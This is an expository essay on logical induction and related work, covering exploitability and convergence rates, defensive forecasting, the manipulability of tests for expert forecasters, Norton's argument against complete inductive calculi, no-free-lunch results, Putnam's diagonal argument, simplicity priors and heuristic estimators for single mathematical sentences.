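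In this picture, the million days of nonsense are a subsidy from M. Suppose the other traders together would order half a share in "1 + 1 = 2" every day at a price of 0. M can hold the price there for a million days by selling to them, at a cost of 500,000 dollars. If the other traders are the trading firm from the algorithm, the 20th trader's copy with a budget of 1 dollar can now win up to

(500,000 + 2 + 1) × 2²¹ dollars,

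or about a trillion. That is still finite, and so the prices are still unexploitable. M can hold whatever opinions we like, as long as it never needs an infinite amount of money to defend them.

### Is "eventually" good enough?

IAFF User 240, a critic who had written a Tumblr essay about the logical induction paper, objected that the definition of exploitation discards all information about rates. It depends on whether a trader can make an infinite profit, but not on how quickly the reasoner closes the gap that the trader was using. The learning theorems therefore apply to one pattern at a time. The reasoner more or less learns each pattern by some day, but there may be no day by which it has learned all of them.

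The algorithm's own prices show how wide this gap is. On any day n, it gives a price above 0 to only finitely many sentences, so it prices infinitely many theorems at 0. For every n, we can therefore make a list whose nth entry is one of these theorems and whose other entries are all "1 + 1 = 2". The theorem about learning lists of theorems applies to this list, yet the algorithm's price for the nth entry on day n is 0.

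The critic compared the criterion to a test that can't distinguish two ways of solving an equation. Newton's method uses the slope of the curve to approach a solution. We could also try all the fractions in an arbitrary order, and we would eventually come as close to the solution as we liked. Both methods converge, but nobody would use the second. The critic also imagined an algorithm that stops adding traders after some number far too large to write out. The algorithm would lose its guarantees, but every price it produced within a human lifetime would stay the same.

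A researcher who had proved similar theorems about forecasting replied that results of this kind are normal. Much of complexity theory and learning theory is asymptotic, and Blackwell and Dubins's theorem on merging opinions gives no rates either. No reasoner could learn all patterns by a fixed date. If two hypotheses make the same predictions for a million days, no person or algorithm can tell them apart on day 1,000. The researcher also pointed out that the construction gives a finite bound on how much a trader can win, and that this bound is inversely proportional to the trader's weight. Comparable results in online learning limit how far a predictor's total loss can exceed that of the best expert it draws on.

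Another participant thought the comparison with complexity theory was too favorable. A slow algorithm is encouraging if we can hope to speed it up, but here a theorem limits that hope. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that for a logical inductor over a theory like Peano arithmetic, no program can calculate, for every theorem φ and margin ε, a day after which the price of φ stays above 1 − ε.

If there were such a program, we could use it to decide whether any given sentence is a theorem, which no program can do. We would search for a proof of the sentence and, at the same time, for a day when its price is lower than the program allows for a theorem. If the sentence is a theorem, the first search succeeds. If it isn't, non-dogmatism keeps the limit of its price below 1, so for some small enough margin the price must eventually be lower than the program allows, and the second search succeeds.

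Skipping the early days doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a reasoner posts only the prices that a logical inductor would reach on days 4, 16, 256, 65,536, 4,294,967,296 and so on, where the nth number is 2 to the power 2ⁿ. If we speed up the deductive process to match, even a trader with exponential computing time can't exploit the new sequence, and a million days of nonsense shrink to four. But the new sequence is also a logical inductor, so it has no computable deadline that covers every theorem either, and its own nonsense could last a trillion days.

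Garrabrant and colleagues concede much of this. They call their algorithm impractical, with "abysmal runtime and uncomputable convergence bounds", and leave open whether a version with a small set of simple traders would work well in some limited field.

### Where the short-run judgment comes from

The appeal to learning theory is only partly right, because many results in that field give numerical bounds. Suppose a learner has a thousand candidate rules, at least one of which is perfect, and sees examples drawn independently from a fixed source. After 231 examples, it can be 99 percent confident that every rule that has made no mistakes so far has an error rate below 5 percent. The learner can calculate this in advance, but only because someone has chosen the thousand rules beforehand.

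The bound on a trader's winnings depends on a similar choice, that of how to list and weight the traders. Once we fix the list and the weights, we can calculate the bound for any trader whose place on the list we know. This answers the complaint that we can say nothing definite about the algorithm after finitely many steps. The criterion itself guarantees only that each trader's winnings have some limit, which can be arbitrarily large.

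The critic and the researcher nearly agreed about this. The critic suspected that the success of any practical method would depend mainly on a good ordering of traders, and that guarantees covering every ordering must also cover lists that begin with an enormous number of useless strategies. The researcher agreed that the ordering expresses a prior, and suggested putting simple traders first for the usual reason that we expect simple patterns to matter more.

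They still disagreed about whether the order could have a better justification. The critic's example was structural risk minimization, a method that considers increasingly flexible classes of rules and balances each class's fit to the data against its flexibility. The formula for the possible error includes flexibility, so the critic thought that the mathematics itself gives a reason to start with the simpler classes. The researcher replied that we can take any list of hypotheses, in any order, and let the nth class contain the first n. The classes become more flexible as they grow, but their order is as arbitrary as the original list. This seems right, and it means that the method works well only if a good hypothesis comes early in the list.

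The point about hypotheses that agree for a million days is also correct, but it excuses only some early mistakes. A reasoner can't be blamed for missing a pattern that hasn't appeared yet. But the criterion also permits the reasoner that assigns probability zero to "1 + 1 = 2" on day 23, even though that reasoner has had the proof since day 1.

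## Can a forecaster avoid losing without knowing anything?

Garrabrant and colleagues' algorithm sets its prices by working out what its traders would order at each price, without considering what any of the sentences mean. A forecaster can predict rain the same way without knowing anything about the weather, and no bettor whose orders vary continuously with the price can make money from it.

### A price at which nobody bets

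Vovk, Takemura and Shafer (2005), in *Defensive Forecasting*, describe this method as a game. Each day, a bettor announces a rule S, which gives the number of shares in "it will rain today" that it would buy at each price p. A negative number means that it would sell. The forecaster then picks the price, and the weather decides the bet. If y is 1 when it rains and 0 when it doesn't, the bettor gains

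S(p) × (y − p).

Suppose the bettor's rule is 0.7 − p:

| Forecaster's price | Bettor's order | Bettor's gain if it rains | Bettor's gain if it stays dry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | buy 0.5 | +0.40 | −0.10 |
| 0.50 | buy 0.2 | +0.10 | −0.10 |
| 0.70 | none | 0 | 0 |
| 0.90 | sell 0.2 | −0.02 | +0.18 |

The forecaster says 0.7, and the bettor gains nothing whether or not it rains. The forecaster has no evidence about rain and found the number by solving 0.7 − p = 0. Its forecast is therefore only as good as the bettor's basis for choosing 0.7, whether the bettor studied the clouds or picked the number at random.

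If a bettor would buy a share at every price, the forecaster says 1. A share never pays more than a dollar, so the bettor can't come out ahead. If a bettor would sell at every price, the forecaster says 0.

A continuous rule that is positive at some prices and negative at others must be zero at some price in between, so these are the only possible cases. Vovk and colleagues conclude that the forecaster can stop the bettor's capital from ever growing, even if an opponent chooses the weather after seeing the forecast.

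By the theorem, a forecaster can avoid losing to a bettor who announces their orders in advance. This is useful because we can design a bettor who would get rich if the forecasts had a particular fault. A forecaster that defends itself against that bettor is sure to avoid the fault. We can also add up the orders of several such bettors and defend against all of them at once.

### Useless forecasts that pass

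How good the forecasts are depends on which faults the bettors can detect. In a recent defence of the method, Perdomo and Recht (2025), in *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting*, start with a forecaster who has to match only the overall frequency of 1s in a stream of bits. It keeps a running total of the outcomes minus its forecasts. If the total is above 0, it says 1, and otherwise it says 0. This amounts to saying 0 on the first day and then repeating the previous day's bit:

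| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Forecast | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Every forecast here is completely wrong. But on any stream of bits, the average forecast after T days is within 1/T of the frequency of 1s, and almost no method can do better on this test.

Perdomo and Recht give an even stranger example. Suppose a forecaster must name a temperature each day, and on 90 percent of days the actual temperature must be no higher than the one named. The forecaster can meet this requirement without looking at any weather data, by naming an impossibly high temperature on nine days out of ten and an impossibly low one on the tenth.

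Calibration is a harder test. The forecaster who repeats the previous bit fails it on the alternating stream, because a 1 follows every forecast of 0. To catch this kind of fault, Vovk and colleagues use bettors who each watch a narrow range of prices and bet against any error they have seen there. Combined and simplified, their orders add up to

S(p) = Σ K(p, pᵢ) (yᵢ − pᵢ),

where the sum runs over past days and K is large when the past price pᵢ was close to p. The forecaster looks for a price near which its past errors cancel out.

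Vovk and colleagues tried this on 1,000 random bits, and the forecasts were almost indistinguishable from those of Laplace's rule. They then added 1,000 zeros followed by 1,000 ones. The forecasts fell fairly quickly during the zeros and began to rise during the ones, but paused near 0.5. Laplace's rule averages over the whole record, so its forecast would still have been about 0.25 when the zeros ended.

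Calibration still doesn't require the forecaster to use the available evidence. Foster and Vohra (2011), in *Calibration*, point out that on the stream 0, 1, 0, 1, …, a forecaster who always says 0.5 is calibrated, and so is one who gets every bit right. A weather forecaster can be perfectly calibrated without looking at the sky. To fix this, Vovk and colleagues suggest adding bettors whose orders depend on the sky as well as the price.

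### Can a tester expose an ignorant expert?

Economists and statisticians studied the same problem from the tester's side. They asked whether a tester could use a record of forecasts to tell an expert who knows the true probabilities from someone who knows nothing.

Philip Dawid showed in 1985 that calibration isn't always possible. If it rains on every day with a forecast below 1/2 and on no other day, the forecaster is badly calibrated whatever the forecasts are.

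Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, showed that a forecaster can escape this trap by choosing its forecasts at random. An opponent picks the weather, knowing the forecaster's method and past forecasts but not its next random choice. They proved that some random method is almost certain to become as well calibrated as we like against every such opponent, even if the forecaster knows no meteorology.

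Their 2011 review gives a short proof. Suppose the opponent had to announce the probabilities it would use to choose the weather. The forecaster could then be well calibrated by reporting those probabilities, rounded to, say, the nearest hundredth. In a finite game where one side's gain is the other's loss, neither side benefits from knowing the other's random strategy in advance (the minimax theorem). The forecaster must therefore have a random strategy that works just as well without the announcement.

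Vovk and colleagues don't need to randomize their forecasts because they only allow bets that vary continuously with the forecast. If it rains exactly when their forecast is below 1/2, their forecasts approach 1/2, and a bettor restricted in this way can't bet very differently at 0.499 and 0.501. Logical inductors use the same method for a sentence that is true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents.

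The two solutions are closely related. If the forecaster finds a defensive forecast of 0.89, it can announce 0.90 with probability 0.8 and 0.85 with probability 0.2, which average to 0.89. Perdomo and Recht show that this small amount of randomness is enough to pass an approximate version of the stricter test.

Alvaro Sandroni proved in 2003 that a very broad class of tests, not just calibration, cannot reliably expose an expert who knows nothing. He assumed only that the tester gives a verdict after a fixed number of days, and that an expert who reports the true probabilities is likely to pass, whatever those probabilities are. For any such test, a forecaster who knows nothing can use a random method to get the same guaranteed chance of passing.

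Suppose the tester may reject a truthful expert at most 5 percent of the time. If the test lasts one day, an ignorant forecaster can pass by saying 0.5. The tester can't reject this forecast after either outcome, because an expert who truthfully said 0.5 would then fail half the time.

A ten-day test gives the tester more ways to reject a forecaster. A forecaster who says 0.5 every day gives each of the 1,024 possible weather records a probability of about 0.1 percent, so the tester can choose 51 of them in advance and reject the forecaster if one occurs. But the records that lead to rejection depend on the forecasts. By Sandroni's theorem, the forecaster can choose among sets of forecasts at random so that the chance of rejection is at most 5 percent whatever the weather.

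In *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests* (2008), Olszewski and Sandroni drop the fixed deadline. An expert gives a tester a complete theory, which states the probability of rain after every possible record. The tester can reject it at any time, based only on the weather so far and the forecasts the theory made along the way. If a true theory passes with probability at least 1 − ε, an expert who knows nothing can choose a theory at random in a way that makes it pass with probability as close to 1 − ε as he likes, whatever the weather.

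However, some tests expose Bob if Alice can also consider what his theory would have predicted after weather that never happened. Bob also has to know how Alice will choose her test, because no single random method gives him a guaranteed positive chance of passing every test of this kind at once.

Another exception requires the tester to assume that the order of the outcomes doesn't matter. *A prequential test for exchangeable theories* (2013) shows that a tester who accepts only forecasts that fit this assumption, and who has unlimited data, can use a test that an informed expert is likely to pass and an ignorant one can't be sure of passing. De Finetti used the same assumption, called exchangeability, to explain how a reasoner could learn from experience.

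More recent work replaces the test with a contract that pays according to what happens. *Testing Experts Who Can Learn* (2023) finds that if expertise means already knowing which model is correct, no contract can both attract every informed expert and deter the uninformed ones.

### Forecasters with limited computing time

The random methods in these theorems may take enormous computing time. Fortnow and Vohra (2009), in *The Complexity of Forecast Testing*, found that some easy tests become very hard to pass without knowledge when the forecaster's computing time is limited.

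Their first result uses the trick that Putnam used against Carnap. Given a forecasting program, a tester with somewhat more computing time can compute a sequence of bits in which the program gives each bit a probability of at most 1/2. The tester rejects a forecaster only if this sequence occurs and the forecaster gave it a probability below ε. An expert who reports the true probabilities therefore fails with a probability below ε. The probability that the program gives the sequence at least halves with each bit, so if the sequence is long enough, the program fails whenever it occurs.

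Their second test is easy for the tester to run. The first part of the bit stream encodes a number, such as 15, and the rest may or may not encode its prime factors, 5 and 3. The tester rejects the forecaster only if the stream contains the correct factors and the forecaster, after seeing the number, gave them a probability below ε. A truthful expert is again likely to pass. But to pass on every possible bit stream, a forecaster would have to give the correct factors of every number a probability of at least ε. We could then factor any number in about 1/ε tries by drawing guesses from the forecasts.

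Fortnow and Vohra thought it unlikely that any efficient method could factor every number, and much of modern cryptography depends on there being no such method. A third test doesn't rely on that assumption. To pass it without knowledge, a forecaster would have to solve the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time.

When computing is limited, a forecaster may therefore have to know something to pass. Foster and Vohra conclude in their 2011 review that if a very complicated forecaster passes a simple test, we should be sceptical of its reliability. This concern applies to the logical induction algorithm, which takes far more time than any of the efficient traders it defends against.

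However, a logical inductor can respond to the factoring test in a way that Fortnow and Vohra's forecasters can't. Suppose the deductive process reveals a new number each day and its prime factors much later. The statement "the factors in the nth block are correct" is easy to write down, so its price on day n must approach a dollar as n grows. But if the digits of the factors look random to every efficient trader, the inductor can price them at their long-run frequencies. It can therefore assign a probability near 1 to the factors being correct without identifying them.

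In the factoring test, the forecaster predicts one bit at a time, so its credences in whole strings are coherent. Only one string encodes the right factors, so a coherent forecaster can be confident that the factors will be right only if it is confident in that string.

### Whose judgment is it?

Suppose a stream contains only 0s, and the only bettor is the one who orders 0.7 − p. The forecaster says 0.7 every day. The bettor never trades at that price, so it never loses money, and the forecast never improves.

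Now add a second bettor who keeps track of the forecaster's errors. It adds up the outcomes minus the prices over all past days and orders a tenth of that total in shares. The combined order is zero when

p = 0.7 + (total of past errors) / 10.

On the first day the price is still 0.7. The outcome is 0, so the total becomes −0.7 and the next price is 0.63. Each later price is a tenth lower than the one before:

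| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 11 | 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price with the first bettor only | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Price with both bettors | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.24 | 0.03 |

If the stream contained only 1s, the price would rise towards 1 instead. The forecaster now learns from experience, although it still just looks for the price at which nobody wants to trade. The second bettor made this learning possible, which suggests that the judgment comes from the bettors and that the forecaster is only good at responding to them.

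Perdomo and Recht take a similar view, although they defend the method. They separate the calculation, which corrects past mistakes, from the assumption that the future will resemble the past. The calculation works whether or not the assumption is true. They stress that a guarantee of doing as well as some baseline is only as good as the baseline.

But a forecaster with many advisers can do almost as well as the best of them without being told which one that is. Perdomo and Recht describe a method that combines the advice of N experts. If the loss on each forecast is the square of its distance from the outcome, the forecaster's total loss exceeds the best expert's by at most (ln N)/2, however long the sequence. With a million experts, this is about 6.9. If one of them predicts every outcome perfectly, the forecaster loses at most about 6.9 over a thousand days, whereas a forecaster who always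 says 0.5 loses 250.

*Defensive forecasting for optimal prediction with expert advice* (Vovk, 2007) shows that defensive forecasting can also handle experts whose advice depends on the forecast, as long as the advice varies continuously with it. Traders in a logical inductor's market also respond continuously to its prices.

This forecaster seems to have learned what the best expert knows. The theorems about manipulating tests don't contradict this, because "ignorant" in those theorems means knowing nothing about the weather before the first day. An ignorant forecaster may know a great deal by the thousandth day if the weather has a pattern and the test would fail a forecaster who missed it. If the weather has no pattern, a forecaster can pass without learning one.

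The forecaster still depends on a reasonable choice of experts. Suppose we include an expert for every possible sequence of a thousand bits, so that one of them is certain to be right every day. There are then 2¹⁰⁰⁰ experts, and the bound rises to about 347, which is worse than the 250 we could get by always saying 0.5. The perfect expert doesn't help because the forecaster can't identify it in time.

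The algorithm for logical induction can include every efficient trader because it weights them unequally. Its programmers don't need to know which traders are reliable, since those that are wrong lose their influence. The traders are part of the algorithm, so crediting the judgment to them rather than to the prices still credits it to the algorithm.

Every bet in the weather game settles by the end of the day, but a logical inductor's bets may take years to settle, or may never settle. For sentences that the deductive process eventually settles, the outcomes still separate good traders from bad ones, but more slowly.

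The deductive process never settles an independent sentence such as Con(PA), so there is no outcome to compare with its price. The trader called Vice can hold that price at one cent by ordering 0.01 − p shares when the price is p. This is the same kind of rule as 0.7 − p, with a different target. In the stream of 0s, a second bettor could correct the price by adding up the forecaster's errors, but with Con(PA) it would have no errors to add up.

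## Is the remaining freedom a defect, and could anything remove it?

A reasoner can be unexploitable and still hold opinions that almost every mathematician would reject, such as a credence of 1/100 in Con(PA). Garrabrant and colleagues claim only that their criterion "captures a portion of what it means to do good reasoning" about logic with limited powers of deduction, and they list several things it leaves out.

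A logical inductor has no way to choose which questions to work on, so nobody can direct it to focus on Goldbach's conjecture. It also has no guaranteed way to answer questions about impossible situations. In 1993, a mathematician could say that if Fermat's last theorem were false, certain unusual elliptic curves would exist. Once the theorem was proved, strict logic allowed any answer, including 1 = 2. The 1993 answer still seems better, but P∞ gives the theorem's falsity a credence of 0, and credences conditional on it need not be sensible. Finally, a logical inductor finds new theories by brute force, trying every efficient method of detecting patterns. Garrabrant and colleagues contrast this with Einstein, who had to invent general relativity before the known oddity in Mercury's orbit could count in its favour.

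It is less clear whether the freedom over Con(PA) belongs on this list. Choosing a logical prior, meaning a coherent set of credences in every sentence, is a different task from predicting the results of slow calculations with faster ones. A reasoner who gives "1 + 1 = 2" a credence of zero for a million days is failing at prediction, but one whose credence in Con(PA) settles at 1/100 may predict calculations very well and still have a strange prior. A remedy for bad predictions might therefore not improve the prior.

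### Can a credence be wrong if nothing will settle it?

On a permissive view, the criterion leaves nothing out, because no credence in a sentence is mistaken if nothing can settle it. Subjective Bayesians say much the same about priors. A reasoner who prices Con(PA) at one cent never has to pay anyone, and its predictions about particular calculations may be as good as any other reasoner's.

But the view that prices matter only when a bet pays out permits too much. Suppose a reasoner prices an independent sentence at 20 cents and its negation at 30 cents. A bettor who buys both for 50 cents never collects, because neither will ever have a proof. (Prices of 60 and 70 cents are still a mistake, since a bettor can sell both for $1.30, spend $1 on a sure dollar to cover them, and keep 30 cents.) Someone who holds the permissive view would therefore have to give up non-dogmatism and, for these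 sentences, the half of the addition law that requires the two prices to total at least a dollar. Anyone who wants to keep non-dogmatism and the full addition law already accepts that a price can be wrong without any bet being settled.

Whether a sentence can be settled also depends on the theory. Peano arithmetic can't prove its own consistency, Con(PA), but the set theory ZFC can. If the deductive process began to reveal theorems of ZFC, a trader who had spent a dollar on Con(PA) at one cent a share would end up 99 dollars ahead. The permissive view is more plausible for sentences that may have no truth value, as some set theorists believe of the continuum hypothesis.

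On a demanding view, some credences in unsettled sentences are unreasonable, and a criterion that allows them is incomplete. Garrabrant and colleagues appeal to a standard like this when they say we would be suspicious of someone who was almost sure, without any reason, that the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of π is a 9. Their theorem about pseudorandom sentences covers long lists of digits, but it places no limit on the credence in a claim about one particular digit before the deductive process settles it.

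By the same standard, 1/100 is a suspicious credence for Con(PA) if there is no reason to doubt the axioms. But 99/100 needs a reason too. Mathematicians can point out that nobody has found a contradiction, and that the axioms seem plainly true of the counting numbers. A logical inductor can learn from the lack of contradictions, but it can't use the second reason, because the deductive process gives it only statements such as "sentence 92305 or sentence 19666 is true", without any information about what either sentence means. Anyone who holds the demanding view has to explain how a reasoner with so little information should arrive at the mathematicians' answer.

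### Norton's argument that no calculus is enough

A sceptic might agree that the criterion is incomplete but deny that any formal rule could complete it. Norton (2015) argues for a version of this view in *The Ideal of the Completeness of Calculi of Inductive Inference*. He calls a system of induction complete if the deductive relations among propositions are enough to determine how strongly some support others, without any outside judgment about which are more likely.

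In Norton's example, an art thief is hiding in Boston, New York, Philadelphia or Pittsburgh. The police learn that the thief is in an Atlantic port, which rules out Pittsburgh. The three remaining possibilities have the same deductive relations to everything else, so a complete system that uses probabilities must give each a probability of 1/3. If the police list ten hiding places in each city, the answer is still 1/3. But if the thief's accomplice at police headquarters divides Boston into 1,000 hiding places instead of ten, the probability that the thief is in Boston rises to 98 percent. If the accomplice divides New York this way instead, the probability for Boston falls to about 1 percent.

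The police could stop dividing the cities, but they would need some judgment about the thief to know where to stop, and the deductive relations don't provide it. Norton argues that if a complete system's answers converge as we divide the possibilities more and more finely, they must all converge to the same value, which makes the system useless.

His proof concerns finite sets of propositions, but the same trick works in arithmetic. Start with two cases, one in which PA is consistent and one in which it isn't. By Gödel's theorem, each case leaves some further sentence open, so we can split it in two, and then split the results, as often as we like. If we spread credence evenly over the cases, the credence in Con(PA) depends on which ones we split:

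| Cases where PA is consistent | Cases where it is not | Credence in Con(PA) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1 | 2/3 |
| 1 | 2 | 1/3 |
| 99 | 1 | 99/100 |
| 1 | 99 | 1/100 |

A symmetry principle could exclude the last row only if it also told us how to divide the cases.

We can't avoid this choice by requiring equal credence in all independent sentences. Let σ be a sentence that PA together with Con(PA) leaves open. Then "Con(PA) and σ" and "Con(PA) and not σ" are both independent of PA, and their credences must add up to the credence in Con(PA). The three credences can be equal only if they are all 0. The negation of Con(PA) is also independent, so its credence would be 0 too, but the credences in a sentence and its negation must add up to 1. So any workable symmetry principle must treat some independent sentences alike and others differently, and we have to decide which.

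The algorithm for logical induction avoids Norton's dilemma because its prices depend on the order of its traders as well as on deductive relations. Norton would call that order external inductive content, and this seems right. But a formal rule can include a list of traders, since the list is itself a formal object. Norton's argument shows only that deduction alone can't justify the list. He thinks the justification comes from facts about each subject, so a good rule for finding thieves need not be a good rule for anything else.

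### No free lunch

A simpler argument for scepticism comes from machine learning. Suppose two predictors guess each bit of a three-bit string after seeing the bits before it. Both start by guessing 1. After that, one guesses that each bit will match the one before it, and the other guesses that it will differ. Over the eight possible strings, their records are identical. Each makes no mistakes on one string, one mistake on three strings, two mistakes on three, and three mistakes on one.

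For any predictor and any length of string, exactly one string produces each pattern of right and wrong guesses, because at each step one value of the next bit makes the guess right and the other makes it wrong. Every predictor therefore has the same average accuracy over all strings of that length. Sterkenburg takes such "no free lunch" results to show that every learning method needs restrictive assumptions, which help it in some circumstances and hurt it in others.

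But counting every string equally is itself an assumption. It amounts to the fair-coin prior, under which past bits give no information about future ones, which is why no method of learning helps. A sceptic can reply that any other weighting is an assumption too, so the theorem doesn't settle the dispute.

What a no-free-lunch theorem rules out also depends on what counts as success. Sterkenburg cites *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald 2022) for the point that free lunches are possible if the standard of success is weak enough. Logical induction seems to be an example. One algorithm meets the criterion for every deductive process, without assuming anything about which sentences the process will reveal. It can do so because the criterion allows any finite loss.

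### Putnam's diagonal argument

Even with unlimited data, no program can learn every pattern that programs can produce. In his argument against Carnap, Putnam held that a universal method of prediction should eventually detect every computable pattern and should itself be computable, since otherwise nobody could use it. He then proved that no method meets both requirements.

The proof uses the same construction that showed P∞ is uncomputable, in which each next bit is one to which the predictor gives credence 1/2 or less (a 1 if there is a tie). A program can generate this sequence, but the predictor never learns it.

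Against Laplace's rule, the construction produces a very simple sequence:

| Bit number | Laplace's credence in a 1 | Actual bit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 0 |
| 3 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 4 | 3/5 | 0 |
| 5 | 1/2 | 1 |

We could easily write a better predictor that learns to expect alternating bits, but the same construction would produce another sequence that defeats it. A more powerful kind of computer doesn't help either. If the predictor had a device that could tell which programs halt, a program with the same device could generate a sequence that defeats it.

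A logical inductor is computable, so some computable sequence must defeat it too. Let the nth bit be 1 if the inductor's price for "the nth bit is 1" is 50 cents or less on day n, and 0 otherwise. PA can prove what each bit is by calculating the price. Once a proof appears, the inductor's price for the sentence about that bit converges to a dollar or zero. But its price on day n for the nth sentence converges to 50 cents as n grows, so it never learns to predict the nth bit by day n.

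This doesn't make the inductor exploitable, because of the two restrictions on traders. A trader that could calculate the inductor's price for itself would know each bit in advance, so it could buy when the bit was 1 and sell when it was 0, earning at least 50 cents a share. But an efficient trader doesn't have time for the calculation. Reading the bit off the posted price doesn't help either, because a trader can't switch abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents.

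The drawback of the first restriction is that a logical inductor must be slower than every trader it is built to resist. If an efficient program could compute a reasoner's prices, an efficient trader could run that program and exploit the reasoner.

The inductor also isn't guaranteed to learn a pattern as soon as it appears. If a program needs 2ⁿ steps to find the nth bit of some sequence, no theorem guarantees that the inductor will price that bit correctly on day n. For large n, it must price the bit correctly by about day 2ⁿ, because by then an efficient trader has had time to calculate it.

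Limiting traders to polynomial time is a choice. If we allowed them exponential time, the reasoner would have more patterns to learn and would need even longer to set its prices. If we allowed every computable trader, no computable reasoner could avoid being exploited. A cleverer program would not remove the need for a limit, so someone has to choose which patterns a reasoner should be expected to notice.

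### Weighting traders by simplicity

We could try to remove the remaining freedom by making the algorithm itself the standard. We would choose a programming language, give each trader a weight of 2^(−n), where n is the length of its program in bits, and fix the order in which the algorithm searches for prices. The algorithm would then give exactly one price for every sentence on every day. This would rule out lists that begin with thousands of useless strategies. It would also rule out Vice, the trader who holds Con(PA) at one cent, since Vice needs a bigger budget than the algorithm allows.

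The new assumption is the choice of language, which in Solomonoff's theory is the choice of a universal machine. Nobody can compute Solomonoff's predictions, so a user has to rely on approximations that stop after a limited time. But Sterkenburg points out that *any* computable method of prediction counts as such an approximation for some choice of universal machine and time limit. The advice to approximate Solomonoff's theory therefore excludes no computable method until someone chooses a machine. Sterkenburg also reports an argument from Neth (2023) that defenders of the theory can't claim both that different machines lead to the same predictions in the long run and that we can use computable approximations, because two approximations may never agree.

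Norton shows that a preference for simplicity also depends on how we divide credence among hypotheses. Suppose there are ten simple hypotheses and a hundred complicated ones. If each group gets half the credence, each simple hypothesis is ten times as likely as each complicated one, but if every hypothesis gets the same credence, the simple ones have no advantage. Norton thinks that a weighting like Solomonoff's amounts to assuming that the world tends to fit simple hypotheses, which we could check only by further induction.

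Even if everyone agreed on a language, simplicity would do little to settle the price of Con(PA). A trader with a target price of one cent for Con(PA) and a trader with a target of 99 cents have programs of almost the same length. If they got equal weight and no one else traded on it, the price would be 50 cents.

### A limit on each trader's winnings

We could instead add a specific limit on a trader's winnings, which the criterion only requires to be finite. For example, we could require that a trader with an n-bit program and one dollar to lose never wins more than 3 × 2ⁿ⁺¹ dollars from day n onwards. A version of the algorithm that adds all the n-bit traders on day n, with the weights described above, meets this limit.

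The limit would end the million days of nonsense early. Suppose a reasoner still prices "1 + 1 = 2" at $0 after the deductive process has revealed it, and a trader orders 2 shares on its first day and doubles the order each day. If the trader's program is 20 bits long, its limit is about $6.3 million. It would pass this on the 22nd day, so the reasoner must correct the price before then.

It wouldn't guarantee quick learning in general, because a trader who buys an unproved theorem still has to wait for the proof.

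The limit also does little to constrain credences in independent sentences. A trader who spends a dollar on Con(PA) at one cent a share gets 100 shares, and is 99 dollars ahead in the worlds where PA is consistent. This breaks the limit only if the trader's program is at most 4 bits long. We could design a language in which some 4-bit program makes this trade, but someone who doubted PA could design one in which the same program buys the negation. So a numerical limit can exclude a credence of 1% in Con(PA) only if the choice of language already favours Con(PA).

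### Estimating a single sentence

In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) instead want a method that makes a sensible guess about a particular sentence from arguments about it, even when there is no record of similar sentences to learn from. The method mainly relies on the presumption of independence. If we know the probabilities of two events but not how they are related, we multiply them to estimate the probability that both happen, and revise the estimate if we later notice a connection.

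For example, twin primes are pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. A random number up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" were independent, both would be true with probability about 1/(ln N)², so there should be about

N / (ln N)²

pairs up to N. This number grows without limit, so there are probably infinitely many twin primes. The same argument predicts infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 1, until we notice that one number in each such pair is even. For twin primes, the known connections only raise the estimate, by about 30 percent.

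A logical inductor has no such rule for a single sentence. Christiano and colleagues point out that noticing this argument would not by itself change the inductor's credence in the twin prime conjecture. The inductor would come to trust arguments of this kind only after seeing them lead to good predictions elsewhere.

Their proposed alternative is a heuristic estimator, an efficient program that takes a statement and a set of arguments and returns a best guess. They list six properties it should have. It should estimate a constant correctly, and its estimate for a sum should be the sum of its estimates for the terms. It should accept ordinary proofs. Irrelevant arguments shouldn't change its estimate, and neither should the order or repetition of arguments. It should presume independence when no argument suggests a connection. In 2022 they knew of no estimator with all six.

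Such an estimator could rule out some credences that the logical induction criterion allows. Christiano and colleagues cite the physicist Freeman Dyson, who believed that reversing the digits of a power of 2 never gives a power of 5, and that nobody could ever prove this. If the digits behave like random digits, each extra digit makes a coincidence about ten times less likely. Once we have checked the powers of 2 with up to ten digits, the expected number of exceptions among the rest is less than one in ten billion. If PA can't settle the first claim, some logical inductors have a limiting credence of 1/100 in it. A good heuristic estimator would have a credence close to 1.

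The new assumption, that connections we haven't noticed don't matter, is sometimes false. For the equation a³ + b³ = c³, the presumption of independence predicts infinitely many solutions in positive whole numbers, with about three among the numbers up to a million. It gives about a 5 percent chance of there being none in that range, but in fact there are no solutions at all. Any solution would generate infinitely many others through a formula, and every large solution would have to come from a smaller one. Once we know this, and that there are no small solutions, the estimated probability that a solution exists falls from almost 1 to 0.

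Christiano and colleagues think such reversals are rare. Euler conjectured in 1769 that three fourth powers never add up to another fourth power. The presumption of independence instead predicts infinitely many but sparse exceptions, and Noam Elkies disproved the conjecture in 1988.

A crude version of the method does worse than Vice on Con(PA). A statement that every number has some property combines infinitely many claims, one for each number. If each claim has a fixed, nonzero chance of being false and we treat the claims as independent, the probability that they are all true is 0. Christiano and colleagues note that a simple estimator like this would give almost every such statement a probability of 0 by default. Con(PA) states that no proof in PA ends in a contradiction, so it would start at 0 too. An estimator could raise that probability in response to a good argument, but someone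 would have to supply the argument.

The choice of arguments also affects the estimate. Suppose A, B and C are each +1 or −1 and we know nothing else about them, so we estimate their sum as 0. A proof that A is +1 raises the estimate to 1. If B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1, and a valid proof has made the estimate worse. Christiano and colleagues expect that someone who searches for misleading arguments will usually find them. Norton's accomplice could mislead this method too, by choosing which facts to point out.

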